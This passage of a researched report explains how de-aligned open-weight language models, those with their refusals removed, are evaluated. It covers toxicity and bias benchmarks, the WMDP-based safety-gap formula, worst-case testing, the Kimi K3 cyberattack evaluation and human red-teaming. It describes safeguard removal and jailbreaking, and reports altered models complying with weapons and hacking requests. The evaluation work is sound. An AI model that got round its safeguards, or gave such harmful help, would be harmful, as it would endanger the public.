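This design doesn't show whether refusals caused these differences. The uncensored models differed from the originals in many ways because their developers had trained them on their own data. Tuck and Verma had also trained all the open-weight models on about 96,000 tweets, some from collections of hate speech and offensive language, which could have weakened the standard models' safety training too. Before measuring toxicity, they discarded generated tweets that were too short, duplicated or contained chatbot phrases such as a refusal to create explicit content. This removed 12.3% of standard Qwen2's tweets but only 2.0% of its uncensored version's, so the comparison leaves out some of the cases where refusals made a difference.

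In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) used RealToxicityPrompts and Perspective, Google's toxicity detector, to compare Llama 3 8B with an uncensored version, which others had trained to refuse less, and with five versions they had trained themselves on ordinary language tasks. They measured the distance between each version's toxicity scores and the original's. The distance for the uncensored version was 0.076, about 20 times the 0.0038 produced by changing only the original model's random sampling settings.

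The most toxic model, however, was one of the five trained on ordinary tasks. Its training data covered describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences. So further training can make a model more toxic even when it isn't meant to remove refusals. If a de-aligned model has become more toxic, a tester should therefore compare it with a copy that had a similar amount of harmless training. Otherwise the tester may blame the loss of refusals for an increase that further training caused in some other way.

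*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports low toxicity for most of the models it tested, and no substantial difference between open-weight and proprietary models. Scores this low leave room to measure an increase after a model's refusals are removed.

### Bias when the model can't decline

A model can treat groups unfairly without writing anything a toxicity detector would flag. The standard test for this is BBQ, which has 58,492 multiple-choice questions in 11 categories such as age, religion and race, according to *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026). A question might mention an older and a younger colleague and ask which is forgetful. The right answer is "unknown" in the ambiguous version, which leaves out that information, and one of the two colleagues in the version that includes it.

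BBQ's score for ambiguous questions depends partly on how often the model answers "unknown". As *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) points out, the score is a product,

$$s = v\,(2w-1)$$

where $v$ is the share of ambiguous questions for which the model picks a person, and $w$ is the share of those picks that match the stereotype. Suppose that a model picks somebody 10% of the time and follows the stereotype in 80% of those cases. Its score is $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$. If an alteration made it pick somebody half the time, with the same preference for the stereotype, the score would rise to 0.30. The model would give five times as many stereotyped answers, which is a real harm, but its underlying preference would be unchanged. Reporting $v$ and $w$ separately avoids the confusion.

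Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silenced Biases*, tested almost exactly this case by suppressing the refusals of Llama 3.1 8B while it answered BBQ questions. The share of ambiguous questions on which it declined to choose fell only from 73% to 69%, and its bias scores stayed about the same. On questions about appearance, for example, the score went from 15.51 to 15.13.

The researchers then removed the "unknown" option from BBQ. The ordinary model still declined 69% of the time, but the model with suppressed refusals declined only 37% of the time and showed more extreme biases. The standard version of BBQ had hidden these biases because "unknown" was always available as a correct answer. In a new set of questions without that option, the model with suppressed refusals was asked which prisoner was likely to reoffend, and it named one racial group 460% more often than an even split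 would give. If the list had ten groups, an even split would be 10%, and the model would have named that group 56% of the time.

That example is one of the more striking ones, and a forced choice can make a weak preference look strong. A model that slightly favours one group will choose it every time if it always gives its most probable answer. Still, a person who wants a machine to rank ethnic groups will phrase the question as a forced choice, and a de-aligned model is more likely to comply.

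Some models seem to keep more of their caution on questions about stereotypes than others after their refusals are removed. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured refusals in four small models and their de-aligned versions. On one of two bias tests, refusals fell from 90% to 13% for Qwen2.5 but only from 95% to 93% for Mistral. Averaged over the four models, refusals fell by about 27 and 41 percentage points on the bias tests, and by about 45 and 52 points on two tests of harmful requests. So a tester who checked only harmful requests would tend to overestimate how readily these models answer questions about stereotypes.

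Ordinary requests can also reveal bias. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared how models explain their answers to questions in African American English and in standard American English, and found simpler explanations for the former. An uncensored Llama 3.1 8B gave even simpler explanations than the ordinary version, with reading-ease scores 11% higher. But this comparison used only the African American English questions, so the gap between dialects may not have grown. The uncensored model may write more plainly for both dialects.

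### Political slant and optimism

Some makers and users of uncensored models hope that removing refusals will also remove political bias. Young cites a test of this idea by Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, on two models and their de-aligned versions. Ko asked each model to say whether statements about Taiwan were true, in English and in both sets of Chinese characters, the Traditional ones used in Taiwan and the Simplified ones used in mainland China. The score for each pair of opposing statements is

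$$d = P(\text{yes}\mid\text{Taiwan's position}) - P(\text{yes}\mid\text{Beijing's position})$$

and the average over the pairs runs from −1 to +1.

For a model from the US company NVIDIA, switching between Traditional and Simplified Chinese characters changed the scores far more than removing its refusals (de-alignment) did. The original model scored +0.58 on statements in Traditional characters and +0.05 on the same statements in Simplified ones, while de-alignment changed its scores by at most 0.06. For a Qwen model, de-alignment removed every refusal about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and moved the scores towards Taiwan's position by 0.21 to 0.34, but the altered model still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic.

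Ko sits in Taiwan's parliament and so has a stake in the subject, but slanted wording matters less because the main comparison is between versions of the same model. The small sample and the heavy compression of all four models, to about two bits per parameter, are bigger limitations.

De-alignment made the NVIDIA model more likely to answer "yes" to statements on both sides. Ko's score largely cancels this out by subtracting one probability from the other, but ToxiGen's yes-or-no accuracy does not correct for it. For example, if 30% of the statements are hateful, and a model answers "yes" to 80% of those and 10% of the benign ones, its accuracy is 87%. If an alteration raised these rates to 90% and 30%, accuracy would fall to 76%, even though the model now identified more of the hateful statements. Separate accuracy figures for hateful and benign statements would show that the model had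 improved on the first and worsened on the second.

Young also cites *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), which looked for side effects on a task unrelated to harmful requests. Gemma 4, Qwen3 and their de-aligned versions used the same briefing notes to predict whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall in the coming week. No model refused to make any of the 21,600 predictions. The de-aligned Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the de-aligned Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both also used fewer words that express uncertainty when they had to criticise their own decisions. Stated confidence fell slightly for Gemma and rose for Qwen.

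No version predicted the market better than chance, so the altered models had become more optimistic without any change in skill. An overly optimistic model could mislead somebody who asks whether a risky plan will work, and neither a refusal count nor a toxicity score would detect that bias. But the same publisher made both altered models, and Fafuła didn't compare them with models altered to a similar degree in some unrelated way. The optimism might therefore come from that publisher's method, or from editing weights in general, rather than from removing refusals.

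### What the detectors get wrong

Continuation tests depend on detectors, which make different mistakes on different models' writing. *HateBench* (2025) tested several detectors on text from language models. Perspective did well overall, but its accuracy on text that people considered not hateful fell from 81.5% for GPT-3.5 to 46.3% for GPT-4. A likely reason is swearing, which appeared in 17% of GPT-3.5's non-hateful samples and 53% of GPT-4's. If those error rates held elsewhere, Perspective would label about 19% of GPT-3.5's output and 54% of GPT-4's as hateful, even if neither model had written any hate speech. A replication, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), found that detectors' performance still depended on which model wrote the text.

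This is a serious problem when comparing a model before and after de-alignment, because de-alignment may change how the model writes. A de-aligned model that swears more but insults nobody could look much more hateful than the original. People would need to read a sample of flagged and unflagged text from both versions to tell whether the model had become more hateful or only swore more.

Training a detector on ToxiGen improves its performance, but less on other material than on ToxiGen itself. Hartvigsen and colleagues measured the probability that a detector scores a random toxic statement above a random benign one, where 0.5 is guessing. Training the HateBERT detector on ToxiGen raised this figure from 0.57 to 0.96 on ToxiGen's own test statements, but only from 0.47 to 0.66 on DynaHate, a set that people had built partly to fool detectors. All the training statements come from one 2020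 model and average about 90 characters, whereas a current de-aligned model may write several paragraphs and use insults that became common after 2022. Because some of ToxiGen's labels are wrong, the detector also learns to treat some mild remarks about minorities as hateful, which partly brings back the fault that ToxiGen was meant to fix.

Averages hide differences between groups. If a detector flagged 2% of a model's continuations for 12 of the 13 groups and 40% for the other, the average would be about 5%, the same as for a model flagged at 5% for every group. Splitting the results by group is easy for continuations, because the tester can generate as many as necessary. It's harder for the 792 statements in the human check. Divided evenly, they would give about 61 per group, of which only about 18 would be harmful. A model that recognised 15 of those 18 would score 83%, with a 95% interval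 from roughly 61% to 94%.

ToxiGen is also in English and reflects an American view of which groups are minorities. Its results may not carry over to other languages. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five language models label texts for hate speech in Urdu script and again in English translation. Depending on the model, 16% to 32% of the labels changed.

Despite its problems, ToxiGen has few good alternatives for testing implicit hate. Of the older datasets that Hartvigsen and colleagues list, the largest has 80,000 tweets, and only 26% of them are free of profanity and slurs. Some datasets consist almost entirely of implicit language, but the largest of those has fewer than 23,000 tweets. Platforms can block slurs with a word list, so someone using a de-aligned model to spread hatred there has good reason to ask for hateful text without slurs. Counting slurs instead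 of using ToxiGen would miss that text. It makes more sense to keep ToxiGen, run the original and altered models on the same prompts, and pay people to check the detector's labels for each group.

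## Testing dangerous knowledge and skill apart from willingness

Testers who can't afford specialists to check a model's technical answers can instead ask it questions with known answers and use a program to mark its responses. If the model might refuse, they also need a way to measure its knowledge that doesn't depend on whether it complies.

### Safe questions about dangerous subjects

The best-known set of such questions is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues released in 2024. It has nearly 4,000 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge that would help somebody build a weapon or attack a computer, but are harmless in themselves. One question is whether a certain chemical agent is a solid, a liquid or a gas at room temperature.

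WMDP is a proxy because the direct test would be dangerous to publish. That test would need realistic requests for help with a weapon and expert answers to grade the model's replies against. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) say they know of no such benchmark and warn that releasing one could pose serious security risks.

Models rarely refuse WMDP questions because the questions are harmless. To be safe, Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at FAR.AI, use a method that gets an answer even from a model that would refuse. Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every token that could come first. The tester looks up the probabilities of the four answer letters and takes the highest as the model's answer:

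$$\hat{a}(x)=\arg\max_{a\in\{A,B,C,D\}} p(a\mid x)$$

A model might give 90% probability to a word that begins a refusal, 6% to B, 2% to A and 1% each to C and D. It would probably refuse if it wrote a reply, but the tester compares only the four letters and records B. This avoids the problem in Meta's cybersecurity tests, where leftover refusals looked like failures of skill.

The method doesn't let the model reason before it answers. Step-by-step reasoning might improve its answers to questions that need a calculation, so the score may understate what it can do. WMDP is also public, so later models may have been trained on its questions, which could raise their scores.

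Removing refusals hardly changes WMDP scores. When Dombrowski and colleagues edited the models' weights to remove refusals, Llama 3.1 8B went from 73% to 74% on the biology questions, and Qwen2.5 72B stayed at 84%. This supports using WMDP as a measure of knowledge, but it also means that WMDP alone can't show how the edit changed the models.

### The safety gap as a formula

To include willingness, Dombrowski and colleagues multiply two numbers. If $a$ is the model's accuracy on WMDP and $c$ is the share of dangerous requests it complies with, then its estimated dangerous capability is $D = a\,c$. The safety gap is the difference in $D$ between the altered model (subscript 1) and the original (subscript 0):

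$$G = a_1c_1 - a_0c_0$$

The compliance figure comes from a separate set of 1,111 open-ended requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A language model wrote them, and a second model discarded any it rated safe. Dombrowski and colleagues made this set because most requests in AdvBench and StrongREJECT are about ordinary crime. They still used StrongREJECT's judge to decide whether each response complied.

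Suppose a hypothetical model answers 70% of the WMDP questions correctly and complies with 10% of the dangerous requests. Its estimated capability is $0.70 \times 0.10 = 0.07$. After its refusals are removed, it complies with 95% of the requests, while its accuracy on the questions stays at 70%. The estimate rises to $0.70 \times 0.95 = 0.665$, so the safety gap is $0.665 - 0.07 = 0.595$.

Dombrowski and colleagues applied the formula to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The table gives their biology results for the original models and for versions with edited weights. They couldn't make a good edited version of the 405B model, so its row uses a version altered by further training. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

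| Model | Accuracy before / after | Compliance before / after | Estimated capability before / after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.57 / 0.56 | 0.02 / 0.67 | 0.01 / 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.03 / 0.85 | 0.02 / 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.00 / 0.98 | 0.00 / 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.99 | 0.15 / 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.03 / 0.80 | 0.03 / 0.68 | 0.65 |
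| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.75 / 0.92 | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.43 / 0.99 | 0.32 / 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.20 / 1.00 | 0.16 / 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.21 / 0.98 | 0.18 / 0.82 | 0.65 |

The main finding is that the gap widens as models get larger. This is broadly right, but the increase isn't steady. Among the edited Llama models the gap peaks at 8B, and for Qwen it is the same at 32B and 72B. The Llama models altered by further training cover all five sizes, with gaps of 0.32, 0.45, 0.53, 0.49 and 0.65.

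The gap between the original and altered models' scores can also grow without the altered model becoming more dangerous. Between Qwen2.5 1.5B and 72B, it grew by 0.55. About 0.33 of that came from the larger original model refusing more, and the rest came from a higher score after alteration. Greater knowledge doesn't explain all of that higher score either. From Llama 1B to 70B, the edited models' score roughly doubled, and higher compliance accounted for about half of the increase (on a logarithmic scale).

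For the same reason, a small gap does not show that a model is safe. Llama 3.1 70B had a smaller gap than Llama 3.3 70B (0.50 versus 0.66) because it refused less to begin with, but after editing the two scored almost the same (0.82 and 0.81). The smallest Qwen model already complied with 74% of the biological requests, and further training lowered both its compliance and its accuracy, so its gap was negative (about −0.15).

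The score after alteration is therefore more useful to somebody deciding whether to publish a model's weights. The gap between the two scores shows how much a test of the original model would have understated the danger. In that test, Llama 3.1 8B would have appeared to pose no danger.

### Guessing, independence and practical help

With four options, a model that knows nothing gets about a quarter of the questions right. If it complies with 95% of requests, its estimated capability is $0.25 \times 0.95 \approx 0.24$, although it has no knowledge to offer. Dombrowski and colleagues don't correct for this. A standard correction is

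$$a^{*}=\frac{a-0.25}{0.75}$$

which turns 0.25 into 0 and leaves 1 unchanged. For the invented model above, $a^{*}$ is 0.60, so the estimates become 0.06 and 0.57.

The correction matters most for small models and hard subjects. On the cybersecurity questions, the edited Llama 1B scored 0.36, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. Correction lowers its estimated capability from 0.26 to 0.10, and that of the edited Llama 3.3 70B from 0.58 to 0.44. This raises the larger model's estimated advantage from just over twice to about four times. The raw formula therefore understates the effect of size that it was meant to show. The correction is also rough, because it assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all four options, when models can often rule out one or two.

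The formula also treats knowledge and compliance as independent. A model might refuse exactly those topics on which it knows most, perhaps because its developer concentrated the safety training there. If $s$ is the share of requests on which the model both knows the answer and complies, then all that follows from $a$ and $c$ is

$$\max(0,\,a+c-1)\;\le\; s \;\le\; \min(a,c)$$

With $a = 0.70$ and $c = 0.50$, the product is 0.35, but the share could be anything from 0.20 to 0.50. With $c = 0.95$, the share must be between 0.65 and 0.70. Dependence is therefore a problem for models that refuse some requests but hardly matters for de-aligned ones, whose estimated capability is close to their accuracy.

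The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* treats capability as the upper limit of the threat and the model's willingness as the critical variable within that limit. This is reasonable for a closed model, where the developer decides how willing the model is. With published weights, any user can raise compliance to nearly 100%, so the threat depends mainly on capability.

A more serious problem is that the formula takes accuracy from harmless questions and compliance from dangerous ones, so nobody has checked whether the answers to the dangerous ones are right. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the formula overestimates models' capability if they do worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones.

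Picking the correct answer from four options is also much easier than giving practical help. If a model got each step of a ten-step procedure right 85% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole procedure right only about 20% of the time. But a user who can check each step, or who already knows most of them, needs less from the model. Only trials with people can measure how much a model helps a novice.

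The same study gives direct evidence that multiple-choice scores miss damage to a model. Dombrowski and colleagues also had a language model grade open-ended answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. After further training to remove its refusals, Llama 3.1 8B kept its WMDP biology score of 0.73, but its trivia score fell from 0.93 to 0.70. When its weights were edited instead, its trivia score was 0.92. A tester who looked only at WMDP would have thought the two altered models were equally useful in biology.

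Finally, nobody has established what WMDP score is dangerous. Bowen and colleagues illustrate this with four closed models from 2024, which they tested on the roughly 400 chemistry questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70% to 75% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. If the cut-off is 60%, o1 and GPT-4o have dangerous capabilities and the other two might be safe even with open weights. If it is 80%, all four pass. Bowen and colleagues don't argue for either cut-off. A model that does very badly on WMDP is probably not much help with these subjects, but a high score is only a reason to run more realistic tests.

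### Compliance without competence

The formula assumes that removing refusals exposes skills the model already had. In the experiment that Young cites, Isaac and Gervais (*Ablating Safety*, 2026) tested whether models also do better work once they refuse less. They suppressed refusals in three small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and gave each model 60 prompts: 30 defensive security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, 20 general tasks and 10 requests for misuse.

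Unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47, or from 3 to 14 of the 30 responses to misuse requests, while the average security score rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

That contrast is less striking than it looks, because the models had refused only 17% of the security tasks before refusals were suppressed, and 11% afterward. If a refused task scores zero, the original models averaged about 0.55 on the tasks they attempted, so attempting another 6% of the tasks should add about 0.03 to the overall score. The observed gain was 0.04, close to what we'd expect if the models' skill had not changed. As a control, Isaac and Gervais also tested a random change of the same kind, which raised the score to 0.47 and left unsafe compliance at 0.10.

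The experiment shows that unsafe compliance can rise sharply with almost no change in measured skill. The scoring program counted a response as unsafe if it contained no refusal and used procedural language. Nobody tested whether the procedures would work, so the quality of the harmful answers is unknown.

Skill can also rise without much change in unsafe compliance. When Isaac and Gervais trained the models on similar defensive tasks, the security score rose to 0.87 and unsafe compliance only to 0.13. But most of the security score came from matching answers to a marking scheme. In a small check that ran the repaired code, the original model and the model with suppressed refusals each passed one task out of four, and the task-trained model passed two.

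The samples are very small, and the results aren't stable. In an earlier pilot with 26 prompts, suppressing refusals lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models by 8 to 12 points, but in the larger test it raised the scores of two of them. I wouldn't use these numbers to predict how a frontier-sized model would behave, but they are enough to reject compliance as a measure of competence.

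Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, separated these abilities inside three open-weight models. They looked for parameters that matter for writing harmful answers but not for ordinary tasks, and set those parameters to zero. They needed to change only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

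The models' StrongREJECT scores then fell sharply, even when the researchers had also removed the models' refusals. A model that could neither refuse nor write a proper harmful answer often produced incoherent text, but it could still largely detect that a request was harmful and explain why. Conversely, removing refusals left the ability to write harmful answers intact.

This matters for the safety gap because a model may know the facts and still be unable to write a usable answer. Orgad and colleagues didn't run WMDP, but the models largely kept their scores on general knowledge tests, some of them multiple-choice like WMDP. They would probably have kept their WMDP scores too. If a judge then mistook incoherent text for compliance, the formula would give a high estimate for a model that could do little harm.

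Testing only that damaged model would cause the opposite error. Further training on harmful examples largely restored its ability to write harmful answers, so most of the knowledge must still have been there, though some of the retrained models copied the form of a harmful answer without usable substance. When Orgad and colleagues tried to remove factual knowledge by the same method, they couldn't separate it cleanly from the model's other abilities. Removing hazardous facts from a trained model may therefore be harder than changing what it is willing to write.

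### Testing the worst case, or leaving less to find

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test how dangerous somebody else could make the model, or keep hazardous knowledge out of it from the start.

OpenAI took the first approach with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The researchers removed the model's refusals and also trained it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Even then, it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

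This is a better test of residual harm than the safety gap, because people who download a model can add skills as well as remove refusals. Its conclusion depends on how hard the testers tried and whether OpenAI had rated o3 correctly. OpenAI also had a stake in the result. The comparison with other open-weight models could let the total danger keep growing, because each release can pass if its developer shows that it is only slightly more dangerous than the last one.

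O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models had much less of the hazardous knowledge and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to teach the material back through as many as 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defences applied after the main training had withstood.

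Filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt, so somebody who connects one to a search engine may get back some of what the developer left out. A test of such a model should include documents and search tools, and WMDP in its usual form has neither. Whether the results carry over to much larger models is also uncertain, as is whether they apply to cybersecurity, where finding a flaw and fixing it depend on much the same knowledge.

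The correction for guessing is especially important here. Suppose a filtered model gets 30% on the hazardous questions and complies 95% of the time once its refusals are removed. The raw formula gives about 0.29, which would suggest a fair amount of dangerous capability. The corrected figure is 0.06, which is much more accurate because the model is mostly guessing.

| | Worst-case testing | Filtering the training data |
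|---|---|---|
| What the developer learns or changes | How capable a skilled adversary could make the model | How much hazardous knowledge the model has |
| When it happens | After training, before release | Before and during training |
| Main result | Maximised gpt-oss stayed below o3 | Knowledge stayed low despite long retraining |
| Main weakness | Later adversaries may do better than the testers | The model can use information supplied by the user |

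Filtering and worst-case testing work well together because filtering lowers the capability that refusals would otherwise have to block, and a worst-case test can check whether that capability fell.

### Publishing results with and without safeguards

These tests help outsiders only if developers publish the results. In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues argued that companies should report test results both with and without safeguards.

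One objection to testing both capability and refusal is that a developer can argue a model is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous capabilities or that it reliably refuses to use them. Bowen and colleagues reply that having both results also helps a developer plan for later models. For open-weight models, a developer can make only the first argument.

Critics also point out that capability tests may miss abilities that better prompting or tools would reveal. Bowen and colleagues accept this and suggest treating every result as a lower bound. A third objection is that making a version without refusals creates a model worth stealing. This is a real risk for a closed model, but it matters less for an open one, because other people will be able to make the same version soon after release.

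Their survey of what companies published in early 2025 found large gaps:

- OpenAI's report on o1 was the most complete, with results for versions with and without safeguards.
- Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models and reported whether it crossed certain thresholds, but didn't say how often that version refused.
- Google reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards in place.
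- Meta wrote that it had detected no meaningful uplift for malicious users from Llama 3.1 405B, and didn't say which version it had tested.
- DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of its V3 model, and Alibaba published only a brief one for Qwen2.

The last three of those model families matter most here because their developers, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish weights. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found much the same, with no sign that any of the three companies had tested its models after removing the safeguards. Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave no methods or results. OpenAI was an exception a month later, when it tested gpt-oss this way. Anthropic, not the model's developer, made the comparison of GLM-5.3 with and without refusals.

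Testing only the released version can also miss refusals that users remove by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues trained some models further on only safe responses, to imitate a customer adapting a model for ordinary use. Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with biological requests still rose from 0% to 86%. If a developer reports only how often the original model refuses, that rate may not hold for the adapted versions that many well-meaning users will have.

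Bowen and colleagues note that the second draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked for a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards.

Government evaluators have filled part of the gap. The full report on GLM-5.2 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, covers the model's capabilities, security and safeguards. According to NIST's summary (2026), GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more robust to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, but the tests used only prompts.

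### What the Kimi K3 evaluation tested

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Their tests, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measure skill more directly than WMDP does, because the model has to carry out an attack in a simulated environment.

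The first was ExploitBench, the browser test also used on GLM-5.3. It has 41 flaws to exploit and gives partial credit for each stage completed toward a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

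The second test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the most capable US models to step 28.5. The gap between 17 and 28.5 is probably larger than it looks, because the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains.

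Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the best closed models. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 40%. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, if somebody directs it and gives it initial access. They also note that the simulation was easier than reality because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path deliberately built in for the attacker.

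The evaluation covered only part of what Kimi K3 might do with its refusals removed. It included no biology or chemistry tests, and UK AISI and CAISI ran only selected cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They report no refusal rate and no results for an altered version of the model. They switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed US models to measure their full capability, but tested Kimi K3 with its own safeguards in place.

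That difference probably affected the results very little, because Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. If it already attempted nearly all of these tasks, removing its refusals would add little, and its safety gap on them would be close to zero. As with the two Llama 70B models, the small gap would reflect weak refusals rather than a lack of skill. The gap could be much larger in biology if the model refuses more requests there.

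The scores are also a lower bound on what the published weights can do, because others can give the model better tools or train it further on security tasks. Newer models can quickly surpass such results. GLM-5.3, released the following month, did produce complete exploits on ExploitBench, although Anthropic's set-up may have differed from the one UK AISI and CAISI used.

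## Human red-teaming and expert grading

UK AISI and CAISI could see from their simulated network how far Kimi K3's attack had got, but most harmful requests have no such built-in check. A benchmark also usually sends every model the same fixed list of prompts, whatever the model replies, and the list misses anything its writers didn't think of. In red-teaming, a tester picks a goal, asks the model for help, reads the answer with some knowledge of the field and decides what to ask next. The tester may ask for more detail when an answer is vague, point out a mistake or combine pieces from several conversations.

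A benchmark would only mark the false proof about primes wrong, whereas a mathematician could ask the model a follow-up question, such as what happens if the list of primes contains only 5. The model might then find that 21 has no prime factor of the right kind, and instead double the product of the listed primes, square the result and add 1. Every prime factor of that number leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4, so the repaired proof works. The hint would have turned a useless answer into a correct one, but the mathematician already knew where the mistake was, and a student who couldn't see it would have been left with the false proof.

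### What 324 crowdworkers found in 2022

Most of the methods and many of the problems appear in an early Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The study collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States, people who do small paid tasks online. Each attack was a conversation, usually of one to four turns, in which the worker tried to make an AI assistant say something offensive or harmful. At every turn the worker saw two responses and chose the more harmful one, and at the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

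The assistant ran on models of 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, each in four versions. The plain version had no safety measures. The prompted version was given examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation in its prompt. The third version generated 16 responses and showed only the two that a separate model scored as least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

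The version that filtered its own responses was the hardest to attack, though Ganguli and colleagues thought it often stayed harmless by being evasive. The version with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as it grew. Size made no clear difference for the plain version, which is the closest of the four to a de-aligned model. The largest plain model presumably knew far more than the smallest, but the workers' task didn't test that knowledge, because a model needs little skill to say something bad. HarmBench has the same limitation when it gives high scores to weak models that comply with harmful requests.

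Ganguli and colleagues had three other people rate each of 1,000 conversations to see whether people agree on what counts as a successful attack. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters by counting the share of pairs who agree. If only three of the four raters call an attack a success, 3 of the 6 pairs agree.

On the five-point scale, kappa was 0.32 among the attacker and the three reviewers. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. If about 35% of attacks succeed, an estimate based on the workers' own ratings, a kappa of 0.49 means that two raters disagree about whether an attack worked about 23% of the time, compared with about 45% by chance.

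Workers would probably have agreed even less on whether the answers were useful. Ganguli and colleagues asked them how actionable the responses were, but saw no clear signal and didn't report the results. They also doubted that crowdworkers could judge answers about weapons or drug chemistry. Among 916 attacks that sought personal information, some of the addresses the model supplied appeared to be invented, and a worker who didn't check them would have counted the attack as a success.

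### When there is no refusal to get past

Most red-teaming since then has tested models with safeguards, where the difficulty is getting a harmful answer at all. People have been good at this. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports that on 240 HarmBench behaviours, human testers who could hold a conversation had success rates 19% to 65% higher than a combination of automated attacks. Human testers are still useful against newer safeguards. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*.

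For a model with safeguards, a natural measure is how much effort an attack takes. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. For a de-aligned model, that cost is close to zero, however capable the model is. Red-teamers therefore waste their time looking for clever wordings, which may also make the answers worse. Their time is better spent finding out how much real help the model can give.

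| | Model with safeguards | De-aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| What testers try to get | Any answer that the developer meant to block | The most accurate and complete answer the model can give |
| What they need to know | How to persuade or trick a model | The subject, well enough to spot mistakes |
| What a failed search suggests | The safeguards may be strong | The model may lack the skill |

De-aligned models seem to vary in how much they can help. According to Origo's *Baljós figyelmeztetés* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the research group Crimson Flare found that some gave only basic or unhelpful advice about weapons, while others gave details that the group considered a national security risk. This is a second-hand account of a broad claim, but counting refusals could not have shown the difference.

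How well a tester can judge a response depends on what the tester knows about its subject. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) describe this from experience in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, as one of them labelled 1,040 responses by hand. An annotator who can program can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country because it sounds plausible.

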